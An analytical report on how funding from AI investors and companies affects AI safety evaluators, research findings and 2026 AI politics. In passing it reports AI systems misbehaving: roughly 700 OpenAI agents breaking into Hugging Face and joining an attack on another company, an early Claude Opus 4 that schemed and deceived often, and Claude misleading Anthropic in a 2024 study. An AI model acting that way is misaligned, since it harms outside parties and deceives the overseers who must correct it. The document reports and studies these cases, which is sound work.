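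However, the ban does not cover investors, so an Anthropic engineer with $50,000 of shares can't donate to METR even though an investor with a far larger stake can. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences and donors who follow the recommendations of Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, and both Schmidt and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic. METR also thanks individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that bought Anthropic shares from the FTX estate.

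METR might defend this on practical grounds. An employee is part of the company under assessment, while an investor usually has no say in how the company handles evaluators. Donors with stakes in AI companies also supply so much of the field's money that refusing all of them would leave few alternatives. METR has found some, since it lists supporters such as The Pew Charitable Trusts and has a contract with the European AI Office. It does not name Coefficient among its funders, although its list is incomplete.

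Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. It is unclear whether OpenAI is paying Apollo. Apollo offers a monitoring product called Watcher, which gives it a commercial interest in how companies see it, whatever the terms of this project. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators with too little access, too few resources or no influence on decisions "may not amount to much".

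Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the condition on shares. It does less well on operational independence, because it needs Anthropic's models and offices to do the work.

### Shares in safety start-ups

Anthropic's test is whether an evaluator owns shares in an AI company, but an AI company can also own shares in a company that does safety work. In April 2025 Goodfire raised $50 million in a round led by Menlo Ventures, a large investor in Anthropic. Anthropic reportedly put in $1 million, its first known investment in another start-up. Goodfire owns its research, and there is no public sign that Anthropic can stop it from publishing.

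OpenAI has therefore invited Goodfire, which its main rival Anthropic partly owns, to study the inside of its models. Anthropic supplied only 2% of the money in that round, so it probably has little influence over Goodfire. The more serious risk for OpenAI may be that its secrets reach a competitor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods for the assessors.

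OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites, but Goodfire turned it down. The sale would have made OpenAI the owner of one of its own assessors and earned Anthropic a profit. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence or that its owners expect it to be worth more later. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks a lot like contract work, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings.

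Some venture funds specialise in AI safety companies. One is the Safe AI Fund, run by Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up programme Y Combinator, who also donates to METR. It typically invests about $100,000 in each company at first. The fund's managers choose the companies, which own what they develop and can keep it secret. Venture funding can pay for tools that no charity would fund at scale. But start-ups need customers and may eventually need a buyer, and frontier labs are the most obvious candidates for both. Investors therefore have little reason to back work that labs would never want, such as gathering evidence that AI development should slow down.

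### Redwood Research and the July break-in

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the outside investigators took no money from OpenAI. Coefficient had granted Redwood $36 million eight months earlier for work on controlling AI systems and on models that only pretend to share their developers' aims, according to TNW. Berger told Smith that organisations like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". The grant meant Redwood had an expert available who did not need a fee, though it was not made for this investigation.

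That expert was Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. He worked with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. OpenAI first planned on two days, then invited them back twice to look at more data. They published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August.

It is more accurate to think of METR and Redwood's work on the report as that of one three-person team than as two organisations checking each other's work. In METR's version of the report, Wijk and colleagues describe Greenblatt as a Redwood employee contracting with METR, and METR now lists him among its own technical staff. Press accounts usually describe METR and Redwood as two outside groups.

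OpenAI did supply the computing, about $400,000 worth of tokens at public prices, which the team used mostly to have AI models read the agents' records. The tokens were probably worth more than the investigators' time, but they are a weak inducement because the team could not spend them on anything else. A larger problem is that the team relied mainly on an OpenAI model that had played a minor part in the incident. They noticed that it sometimes described the agents' behaviour too favourably.

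OpenAI had more influence through the scope of the work. The investigation covered seven agreed questions and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. It left out earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's internal investigation and its plans to fix the problem. The team also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. The team could therefore establish a lot about what the agents did that week, but much less about whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

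Wijk and colleagues wrote and published the report themselves. They had the right from the start to describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted in the text. They also edited the report for structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to other feedback from OpenAI.

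The changes to emphasis and tone are the hardest for outsiders to assess, because nobody has published the earlier draft. They may only have made a rushed report easier to read. The published version is unflattering to OpenAI, since it describes about 700 of OpenAI's agents joining an attack on another company. OpenAI also published its own report, which the investigators had not seen in advance and did not check.

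Coefficient's main donors were early investors in Anthropic, and Redwood had worked with the company on a 2024 study of Claude, with Greenblatt as lead author. Such ties might make an investigator harsher on OpenAI, while the need for future access would encourage leniency. There is no evidence that either affected the findings, and the 2024 study was unflattering to Anthropic because it showed Claude misleading the company.

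OpenAI later fired three employees who worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak, who had been its technical contact for the investigators. It is unclear whether his work with the investigators had any bearing on his firing. Korbak told followers in November that Altman's promise of employee-like access had been "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

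## Does the source of the money change what researchers study and find?

Wijk and colleagues changed the tone and emphasis of their report on the July break-in after hearing from OpenAI, and readers cannot tell whether the changes mattered. Most influence on research is even harder to detect because it isn't visible in any single paper.

Sponsorship bias is the tendency of studies to favour the interests of whoever paid for them. Funders can cause it by deciding which topics get money or by choosing researchers who already share their views. Researchers can avoid saying things that might cost them their next grant, even if nobody has asked them to. A researcher or sponsor can also distort the published evidence by changing the analysis or leaving a study unpublished.

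Outsiders can't tell from a research group's silence on a topic whether its researchers are holding something back. Suppose a donor with Anthropic shares funds a group that never publishes anything on whether Anthropic should stop training larger models. The donor may have paid only for interpretability work, or picked a group that had no objection to larger models. Or the group may have wanted to raise the question but been afraid to, or written a paper and shelved it. The researchers held something back only in the last two cases.

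### Medicine and tobacco

Medicine has by far the best evidence on sponsorship, because most clinical trial reports name their funders and many trials test similar treatments in similar ways. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored drug and medical device studies with studies that had other sponsors. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

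| Outcome | Risk ratio, industry compared with other sponsors | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

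The first figure means that if 50 out of 100 studies with other sponsors found that a treatment worked, about 64 out of 100 industry-sponsored studies would. Cochrane rates the quality of this evidence as moderate and the quality of the evidence on overall conclusions as low. We can learn almost nothing from the estimate for harms because it is so imprecise.

The industry-sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard quality checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who gets which treatment. Companies may gain their advantage when they design a trial, for example by comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an old one. Some of the gap could also be innocent, since a company that abandons its worst drugs early will mostly run trials of better ones. But that would not explain why the conclusions of industry-sponsored papers more often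 did not match their results.

The pattern also appears in recent, prominent research. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry sponsors. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials that industry funded alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. The odds ratio of 2.9 makes this difference sound larger than it is.

Industry-funded studies do not always report larger benefits. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled 49 animal studies of statins, a type of heart drug, and found larger benefits in the studies without industry money. However, 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies reached conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of 28 others. The industry-sponsored studies may have found smaller benefits because a company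 deciding whether to pay for human trials first wants to know how well the drug really works. An AI company may have a similar reason to want accurate research on whether its own safeguards work.

Tobacco is a much more extreme case. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* describes a 1998 study in which she and a colleague compared 106 review articles on the health effects of second-hand smoke. The odds that a review found no harm were 88 times higher if the tobacco industry had sponsored it. The reviews' quality, topic, year and peer-review status made no detectable difference. The confidence interval runs from 16 to 477, so the estimate is imprecise, but even a 16-fold difference in odds is very large.

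Tobacco companies influenced the choice of topics too. From 1989 to 1993, their Center for Indoor Air Research gave about $11 million to projects that scientific advisers had reviewed and $4 million to projects that tobacco executives had reviewed. Of the projects that scientists reviewed, 70% were about pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Almost two-thirds of the projects that executives reviewed were about second-hand smoke, but most of those measured people's exposure rather than the effects on their health. A researcher could study other pollutants honestly and still help the companies divert attention from smoking.

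These findings apply only partly to AI safety. A drug company wants studies to show that its drug works, but a safety donor with AI shares has mixed interests, because evidence of danger may lower the value of those shares while supporting the reason for giving. Bero expects public health groups to emphasise harm, just as industry groups play it down, and safety donors might likewise encourage exaggeration. An alarming result can also make an AI company look good by making its model seem powerful. It is therefore often unclear which findings the donor would prefer.

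Safety donors usually have less control over the research they fund than a drug company, which may design the trial and employ some of the authors. But AI safety researchers have fewer funders to choose from. Donors who own or have owned a stake in a frontier lab supplied about 70% of the field's philanthropic money in 2025. A researcher who loses the support of one or two of them may struggle to replace it, which makes self-censorship a more serious worry than in a field with many independent funders.

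### What studies of AI research have measured

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) popularized the comparison between AI and tobacco, arguing that large technology companies were using university funding much as tobacco companies had. It argued that this funding could improve a company's image, influence researchers' questions and help the company find sympathetic academics. New Statesman (2021) reported the paper's finding that 58% of the North American AI ethics academics surveyed were looking to big technology companies for money. This shows how many researchers might be open to influence, but not whether the money changed their work.

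Disclosure has been poor even in work meant for policymakers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises an article on AI regulation whose 17 authors included five with undisclosed for-profit affiliations. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies.

Estimates of how much AI research has industry ties depend on how those ties are defined. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share of papers with company funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These are minimum figures because they count only funding that authors acknowledged. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) counted authors' affiliations instead. Of 58,687 papers on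 language processing, 28% had at least one author from a company, and in 2024 the share was over a third. The main professional body in that field did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest.

Industry-funded papers also seem to be more influential. Gnewuch and colleagues found that 12% of them were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. Companies can pay for more computing power and hire well-known researchers, so this difference is weak evidence of bias.

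Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, come closest to measuring whether companies choose different safety topics from universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025, and used an OpenAI model to help identify 1,178 about safety and reliability. These made up 16% of the companies' papers, compared with 12% of the universities'. But the companies concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and focused less on bias and on what happens once people use the models.

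The counts below come from a keyword search of titles and abstracts, with each paper divided among its authors' institutions. The percentages are shares of each group's generative AI papers.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
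| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and reward hacking | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| False statements and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies neglect the risks of AI products in use, and the numbers support this for misinformation and medicine. However, companies devoted twice as large a share of their papers as universities did to false statements and coding errors, which are also problems with products in use. Customers complain about those errors, so companies have a commercial reason to study them. A preference for studying problems that affect sales explains this pattern better than a general wish to avoid bad news, but many of the counts are very small.

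Strauss and colleagues also attribute the focus on models before release to beliefs about existential risk, which they say spread from companies to universities through places such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Open Philanthropy helped launch that centre in 2016 with a grant of about $5.6 million. Safety donors very likely affect which topics researchers choose, because that is usually the point of their grants. It is less clear whether owning shares in AI companies makes donors avoid funding topics they would otherwise support.

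More detailed evidence comes from research on social media. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, studied 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They found that 49% had an author with recent ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, but only 20% revealed any tie. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had ties that the authors should arguably have declared. (Google and Meta had paid for conference accommodation for two of the study's own authors, who disclose it.)

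A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all company support, measured in years. Papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share false news, and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. One would expect this if companies preferred research that blamed users, but the study could not show why it happened. Companies may have changed researchers' priorities or supported people who already wanted to study users.

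*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls the second possibility "industrial selection". A company funds scientists whose honest methods tend to produce answers that suit it, then does not interfere with their work. The money helps their careers, and their views become more prominent in the field even though nobody has changed their mind.

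They also give an example of how results can lean one way without fraud. Researchers working with Meta found that leaving its platform before the 2020 US election reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The p-value, which is the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if there were none, was 0.015, below the usual limit of 0.05. After correcting for testing many outcomes at once, the researchers got 0.076, so they did not count it as an effect. Meta's own study of the platform's benefits to well-being had used a looser limit of 0.1. The correction is good practice, but a company that tests for harms more strictly than for benefits will find more benefits.

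There is much less evidence on self-censorship. In interviews for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), some experts in AI safety and ethics doubted that industry research was rigorous and neutral. One policy manager at a nonprofit paid for student fellowships at universities, partly because academic institutions seemed more neutral. Another participant thought that AI safety researchers were prejudiced against academic work. Interviews like these record people's suspicions and don't measure how often researchers censor themselves.

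No study appears to have isolated the effect of safety donors' stakes in AI companies on the research they fund. The studies above cover company money and company employees, and most are not about AI safety. They make it reasonable to worry about donors such as Tallinn and Moskovitz, but we cannot infer from them the size of the effect or even its direction.

### Capture without anyone intending it

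In March 2026 a writer sympathetic to effective altruism argued online that donations from Anthropic's staff could capture the organisations that oversee the company. A body is captured when it comes to serve the interests of the industry it is meant to oversee, whether or not anyone intends this.

The argument is that a series of reasonable decisions can skew which groups get funded. Effective altruists decided that AI safety was important, so many of them went to work at AI companies. Those who joined Anthropic became rich when it became extremely valuable. They now give through advisers and charities that their movement built, and some of the money goes to groups that evaluate Anthropic or propose rules for it. Donors will prefer groups whose work fits their view of safety, which their colleagues and employer have helped to form. Groups that want Anthropic to stop will get less, although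 nobody has told anyone to exclude them.

The writer thinks the weakest part of the argument is the step from many individual preferences to capture, because a community that funds work it believes in is not obviously doing anything wrong. The writer answers that capture begins once an organisation's funding weakens its ability to publish findings that would threaten the funder, even if it currently has no such findings. This is a sensible reason to worry about dependence, but it also makes capture very hard to disprove. A group can publish one critical report after another and still be accused of being unable to publish a more damaging one.

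The writer takes several counterarguments seriously. Governments and foundations outside the movement are funding more AI safety work, and might dilute Anthropic money enough to remove the problem. Anthropic employs thousands of people who disagree with each other, and some may pay for criticism of it, just as some drug company employees support critics of their industry. Grantmakers might also have better safeguards than the writer knew about. (Coefficient's public conflict-of-interest policy covers staff, but does not mention donors' holdings.)

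A reader replied, and the writer agreed, that much of the selection happens when Anthropic hires people, before their work or wealth can affect them. This weakens the case for influence, since people who join because they already believe in Anthropic's approach would probably fund similar research whatever their shares were worth, but it does not make the resulting research more varied.

The writer made three predictions for the next five years, which can be compared with the field at the end of 2026:

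| Prediction for 2031 | Position in late 2026 | Weakness as a test |
|---|---|---|
| Money from Anthropic shares supplies more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits | Probably under 10%, though the holdings of some donors are unknown | Measures dependence, not whether anyone changes their work |
| Groups that recommend binding limits on frontier AI grow more slowly than the field | Nobody appears to have published a full comparison | Donors may honestly think those groups are less effective |
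| METR's budget grows more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it finds major government or non-industry funding | No comparable budgets are public | METR refuses donations from employees of frontier labs |

The estimate of under 10% assumes that all of the roughly $150 million expected this year from Tallinn, Macroscopic and Schmidt comes from Anthropic shares, which overstates the shares' contribution. But it leaves out Longview's clients, who might also be giving Anthropic money. If funding from everyone else stayed at about $1.6 billion a year, Anthropic money would make up more than 40% of the total once it exceeded about $1.1 billion a year. Spending a tenth of the staff's pledges and company matches over six years would be enough to reach that level. The first prediction could therefore easily come true even if every recipient remained as critical as before.

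The third prediction has the opposite problem. METR's refusal protects its independence, but could also let its rivals grow faster.

The writer also said the argument would be proved wrong if both sources outside the industry supplied more than half of the field's funding and safety groups' findings led to binding limits on Anthropic. The second condition is very demanding, because legislators might ignore excellent independent research. It is also unclear what counts as "industry". Most of Coefficient's money comes from Facebook shares, and Facebook's parent company builds advanced AI. If that money counts as independent, more than half of the field's funding probably comes from outside the industry already. Otherwise, the field depended on industry long before Anthropic's staff became rich.

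### Findings that companies probably did not want

Several groups with money from AI investors have published results that an AI company would rather not see. In May 2025 Apollo Research, which had received grants from Open Philanthropy, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Apollo advised Anthropic not to release that version because it schemed and deceived so often. Moskovitz had been an early investor in Anthropic, so Apollo's advice went against the interests of a company linked to its funder. However, Anthropic published the advice itself and released a later version of the model, so the finding probably did it little harm.

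METR's study of programmers in July 2025 was less convenient. METR asked 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks and decided at random when they could use AI. The developers mostly used Claude. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed that it had made them faster. Programming was one of Anthropic's most important markets, and some of METR's supporters have links to early investors in the company. (The study covered tools from early 2025 and is a poor guide to current ones.)

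The Future of Life Institute has also criticised companies connected to its founders and donors. In its July 2025 index of AI companies' safety practices, a panel of outside experts gave Anthropic, in which Tallinn had invested, a C+ and Musk's xAI a D. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing an existential catastrophe, a result an investor would be unlikely to want, though a sceptic could point out that Anthropic's C+ was the highest overall grade in the index.

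Even direct funding from a company has not always prevented results that embarrass it. OpenAI paid for the benchmark on which Epoch later gave the public version of o3 a much lower score than OpenAI had announced.

Reports critical of OpenAI are weaker evidence that researchers are independent of Anthropic's investors, who may not mind bad news about a competitor. The METR and Redwood investigation of the July break-in, for example, shows that groups with this funding can criticise a frontier lab, but not that they would be equally frank about Anthropic.

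These cases show that money from AI investors does not always silence criticism, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it reduces criticism. If a field would have produced 20 unwelcome findings in a year, and nervousness about funding cut that to 10, outsiders could still name 10 examples of independence. All of the cases also involve findings about a particular model or company's conduct. A campaign to stop frontier development altogether would threaten a shareholder much more.

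### Who pays for campaigns to halt AI development?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. In late 2025 it tried to raise $6 million, and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match the first $1.6 million in donations. A halt would probably destroy much of the value of Tallinn's stake in Anthropic, so the offer is strong evidence that the stake does not determine all of his giving. The offer also fits his earlier public support for speed limits and an off-switch.

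Open Philanthropy gave the institute $7.7 million in 2020, some of it from a donor other than Good Ventures. There appears to be no record of a later grant that large. The institute was then mostly doing technical research and had not begun its campaign for a halt, so the grant is weak evidence of whether Coefficient would support that campaign today.

The Future of Life Institute is much richer, mainly because of Buterin, who has no known stake in a frontier lab. It organised the 2023 call for a pause, and in October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Buterin's 2021 gift came before both campaigns, so it cannot have been a reward for them, but it may have made them easier, since the institute no longer needed to please AI investors.

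PauseAI, which organises protests for a halt, is far smaller and appears to rely mainly on individual donors. Large funders may avoid it because of their shares in AI companies, or because they think protests are ineffective, worry about alienating politicians, or disagree that a halt would make the world safer. Its small budget is consistent with all of these explanations.

The funding gap between these campaigns and technical research is large. Coefficient's recent award to Redwood is more than $35 million a year, about six times what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was trying to raise. We would expect Redwood to cost more, because its experiments need expensive computing and AI companies want to hire its staff. The comparison fits the prediction that campaigns for binding limits will fall behind, but to test the writer's explanation we would need to know which campaigns applied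 for money, what they asked for and why funders refused.

### How to tell influence from agreement

Comparing funded and unfunded researchers will usually exaggerate the effect of the money, because donors choose people they like. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing the same researchers' work before and after they join a company. This could also work for grants, if there is a control group.

Suppose that half of all papers on AI policy recommend strict limits on AI companies. A donor with AI shares funds a group of researchers who had recommended such limits in only 20% of their papers. After the grants, the figure falls to 12%. It would be wrong to blame the donor's money for the whole gap between 50% and 12%, since 30 points of it existed beforehand. Now suppose that similar applicants who narrowly missed a grant went from 20% to 18% over the same period:

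> Estimated influence = (12 − 20) − (18 − 20) = −6 percentage points

The drop of 2 points among unsuccessful applicants reflects changes that would have happened anyway, such as a shift in political fashion. The remaining 6 points are a reasonable estimate of the grants' effect, as long as the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Even then, a grant from any donor might have had the same effect. To isolate the effect of the donor's shares, researchers would need to repeat the comparison with a donor who held similar views but owned no part of an AI company.

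Answering this question would require information that grantmakers mostly keep private. Most importantly, researchers would need a ranked list of applications, including the rejected ones, so that they could compare applicants just above and below the cut-off. The recommenders' numbers in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process might work for this comparison. Researchers would also need to know when each donor bought or sold shares. To keep the assessment fair, readers could rate how critical each paper is without seeing its authors' names or funders.

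Another approach is to look for uneven treatment. If grantees became gentler towards Anthropic but stayed equally critical of OpenAI, a general change in their views about AI probably wouldn't explain the difference. The end of the lockup on Anthropic shares in 2027 may help, because many donors will suddenly have more money to give for reasons unrelated to what their grantees published. When FTX collapsed, some safety groups abruptly lost a funder that owned Anthropic shares, so researchers could also check whether those groups became more critical of Anthropic afterwards. This test is rougher because losing the money would also have disrupted the groups' work in other ways.

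These comparisons would all miss papers that were never written. In anonymous surveys, grantees could report whether they had dropped a project or softened a conclusion because of a funder. Researchers could also publish their plans before they start, which would make it easier to notice a missing study or a change in the analysis.

A simple comparison would need about 200 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as big as the one Cochrane found for effectiveness, assuming half of the papers in the control group reached the favourable result. Coefficient made more than 200 technical AI safety grants in 2025 alone, so a study of that size looks feasible if Coefficient shares its rejected applications.

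## Does the money shape AI laws and standards?

Frontier labs and their shareholders also spend money on politics, and safety donors pay for some of the policy research that legislators read. Three effects of this money are easy to confuse. Access means a funder's people can talk to officials or work alongside them. Influence means an official decides something differently as a result. The outcome is the law, standard or election result that follows. A company can have good access but no influence, and it can benefit from a law it did nothing to bring about.

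### What charities and political groups may do

US law separates charitable from political money mainly by the kind of organisation that receives it.

| Recipient | Lobbying for laws | Supporting candidates | Naming donors publicly | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity, under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code | Limited for public charities, almost none for private foundations | Forbidden | Required only for private foundations | OpenAI Foundation |
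| Social welfare group, under section 501(c)(4) | Unlimited | Allowed if it is not the group's main activity | Not required | Public First Action |
| Super PAC | Not its purpose | Unlimited advertising, but no coordination with candidates | Required | Leading the Future |
| Company PAC | Not its purpose | Direct gifts to candidates | Required above $200 | AnthroPAC |

Charities can also pay for policy research, which usually doesn't count as lobbying. Anthropic set up AnthroPAC in April 2026. Employees fund it and can each give at most $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

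Anthropic made a much larger political gift to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, giving it $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Canelakes calls this policy spending, not charity. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, Anthropic had barred the group from spending the first gift on election advertising, but disclosed this only after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with a ban on political contributions by government contractors. Many journalists had assumed the gift would pay for such advertising. Anthropic (2026) states that the restriction covers both gifts and applies to federal, state and local races.

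The restriction matters less than it seems, because a gift for one purpose can free up other money. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic's July gift would bring that to at least $100 million. Under the usual reading of the tax rules, a group like this must spend less than half of its money on candidates, so its limit would be just under $50 million, or just under $30 million without Anthropic's $40 million. Anthropic's gifts therefore allow up to $20 million more in election spending, even if every Anthropic dollar pays for public education. The higher limit probably made little difference in 2026, since the group's super PACs had spent only about $23 million by October.

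Both sides also use groups that can keep their donors secret. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million of the money Public First Action had passed to its super PACs came from unnamed donors rather than Anthropic. Leading the Future, Public First Action's main opponent, has a similar affiliate, Build American AI.

### Who paid for the 2026 campaigns

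Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, wants one federal set of AI rules that would override stricter state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, gave it $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. Citation Needed's online tracker, *Leading the Future*, puts the total raised by the network's super PACs at $80.8 million. These four people gave about 93% of it.

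| Network | Money raised | Federal election spending | Main known donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $80.8M by its super PACs | $37.6M in 50 races | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans |
| Public First | At least $100M, including $40M barred from election use | $23.3M in 14 races by October | Anthropic; six of its employees gave $3.2M to the super PACs |
| Meta's groups | $65M for two of them | They concentrate on state races | Meta |

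Dario Amodei gave $1 million of the total donated by employees, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. The tracker also describes Anthropic as the network's chief funder, which is misleading about the election advertising because the company restricted how its money could be used.

Meta put its $65 million into two super PACs, one for California and one for states across the country, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). A Meta vice president told Quartz that a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" threatened American innovation. Meta has other groups for Texas and Illinois. An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, found that all of Meta's groups had spent a total of $1.9 million by June. No final spending total appears to be public.

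AI super PACs together spent $79 million on congressional races for 68 seats by election day, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). About $50 million helped Democrats and $29 million helped Republicans. The total includes spending by several smaller groups, some of which want stronger regulation.

### What the campaigns won

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. He ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him, and Public First spent $13.2 million for him, more than half of its total. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

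Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but that doesn't prove its advertising caused his defeat, especially since his supporters spent more. The seat still went to a supporter of AI safety. The campaign's real purpose may have been to frighten other legislators, and election results can't show whether any of them have since avoided writing AI bills.

In its largest general election campaign, Leading the Future backed Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. It spent $5.2 million on her, including in the primary, but she lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Public First helped unseat a Republican congressman in Colorado, but a candidate it had supported in an Alabama primary lost in November, according to White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

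Both networks backed many winning candidates, but most would have won anyway. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found in late October that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. White describes backing safe candidates as a way to buy or reward loyalty. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future was modelled, shows how win rates can mislead. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) counts wins in all 74 races where Fairshake's candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but in only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

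Some of the people paying for these campaigns have had doubts. Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction", according to Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026). Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (2026) attributes the decision to staff pressure. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

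In California, by contrast, technology companies and investors spent at least $50 million on legislative races and helped to elect nine business-friendly Democrats (Wolffe, 2026, *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election*). KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* reports that most of the victories came in safe Democratic districts. Money can still affect these races because two Democrats sometimes advance to the general election, and donors can help the one who is friendlier to business. But these donors care about data centres and other issues as well as AI safety, and the new legislators have not yet voted on anything.

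### Fellowships, think tanks and standards

Money may affect AI policy mainly through channels other than elections. In 2024, Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or affecting what officials think is worth discussing, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Although these are informed opinions rather than measurements, they suggest that looking only at campaign money would miss a lot.

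**Fellowships.** The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays AI and biosecurity specialists to work in Congress and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy was its main early funder. Politico reported in October 2023 that Horizon fellows were working in Senate offices and agencies that were writing AI policy. Critics told Politico that the network was shifting attention from present harms to speculative disasters, and that the licensing rules some safety advocates wanted would protect leading labs. Horizon has said that it takes no policy positions and that fellows answer to the offices where they work.

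The fellowships clearly provide access. Influence is much harder to show, because an office that wants an AI specialist probably cares about AI already. Congress also never passed the licensing system that worried the critics.

**Policy institutes.** RAND, a large research organisation, received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. That December, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, including its reporting requirements for powerful models. Critics objected that a tech billionaire's money was behind the advice. RAND confirmed its involvement, but said it was responding to government requests and that its funders did not determine its findings.

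RAND also had a direct link to Anthropic through its chief executive, Jason Matheny, who was one of the first five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust while the government was preparing the order. He left the Trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. RAND's role in the order is better evidence of influence than the fellowships, because its people worked on the text, although officials may have wanted similar rules anyway. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

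**Moves into government.** Paul Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was another of Anthropic's first trustees. In April 2024 he left the Trust to head AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested models. A month earlier, VentureBeat had reported that some staff at the institute's parent agency were threatening to resign because they thought his links to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, defended the institute's new leaders as the best in their fields.

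Christiano had real expertise, and the institute had no power to block a model, whatever he recommended. But his move there illustrates how hard it is for a government to find experts who have never worked for, advised or helped govern a frontier lab.

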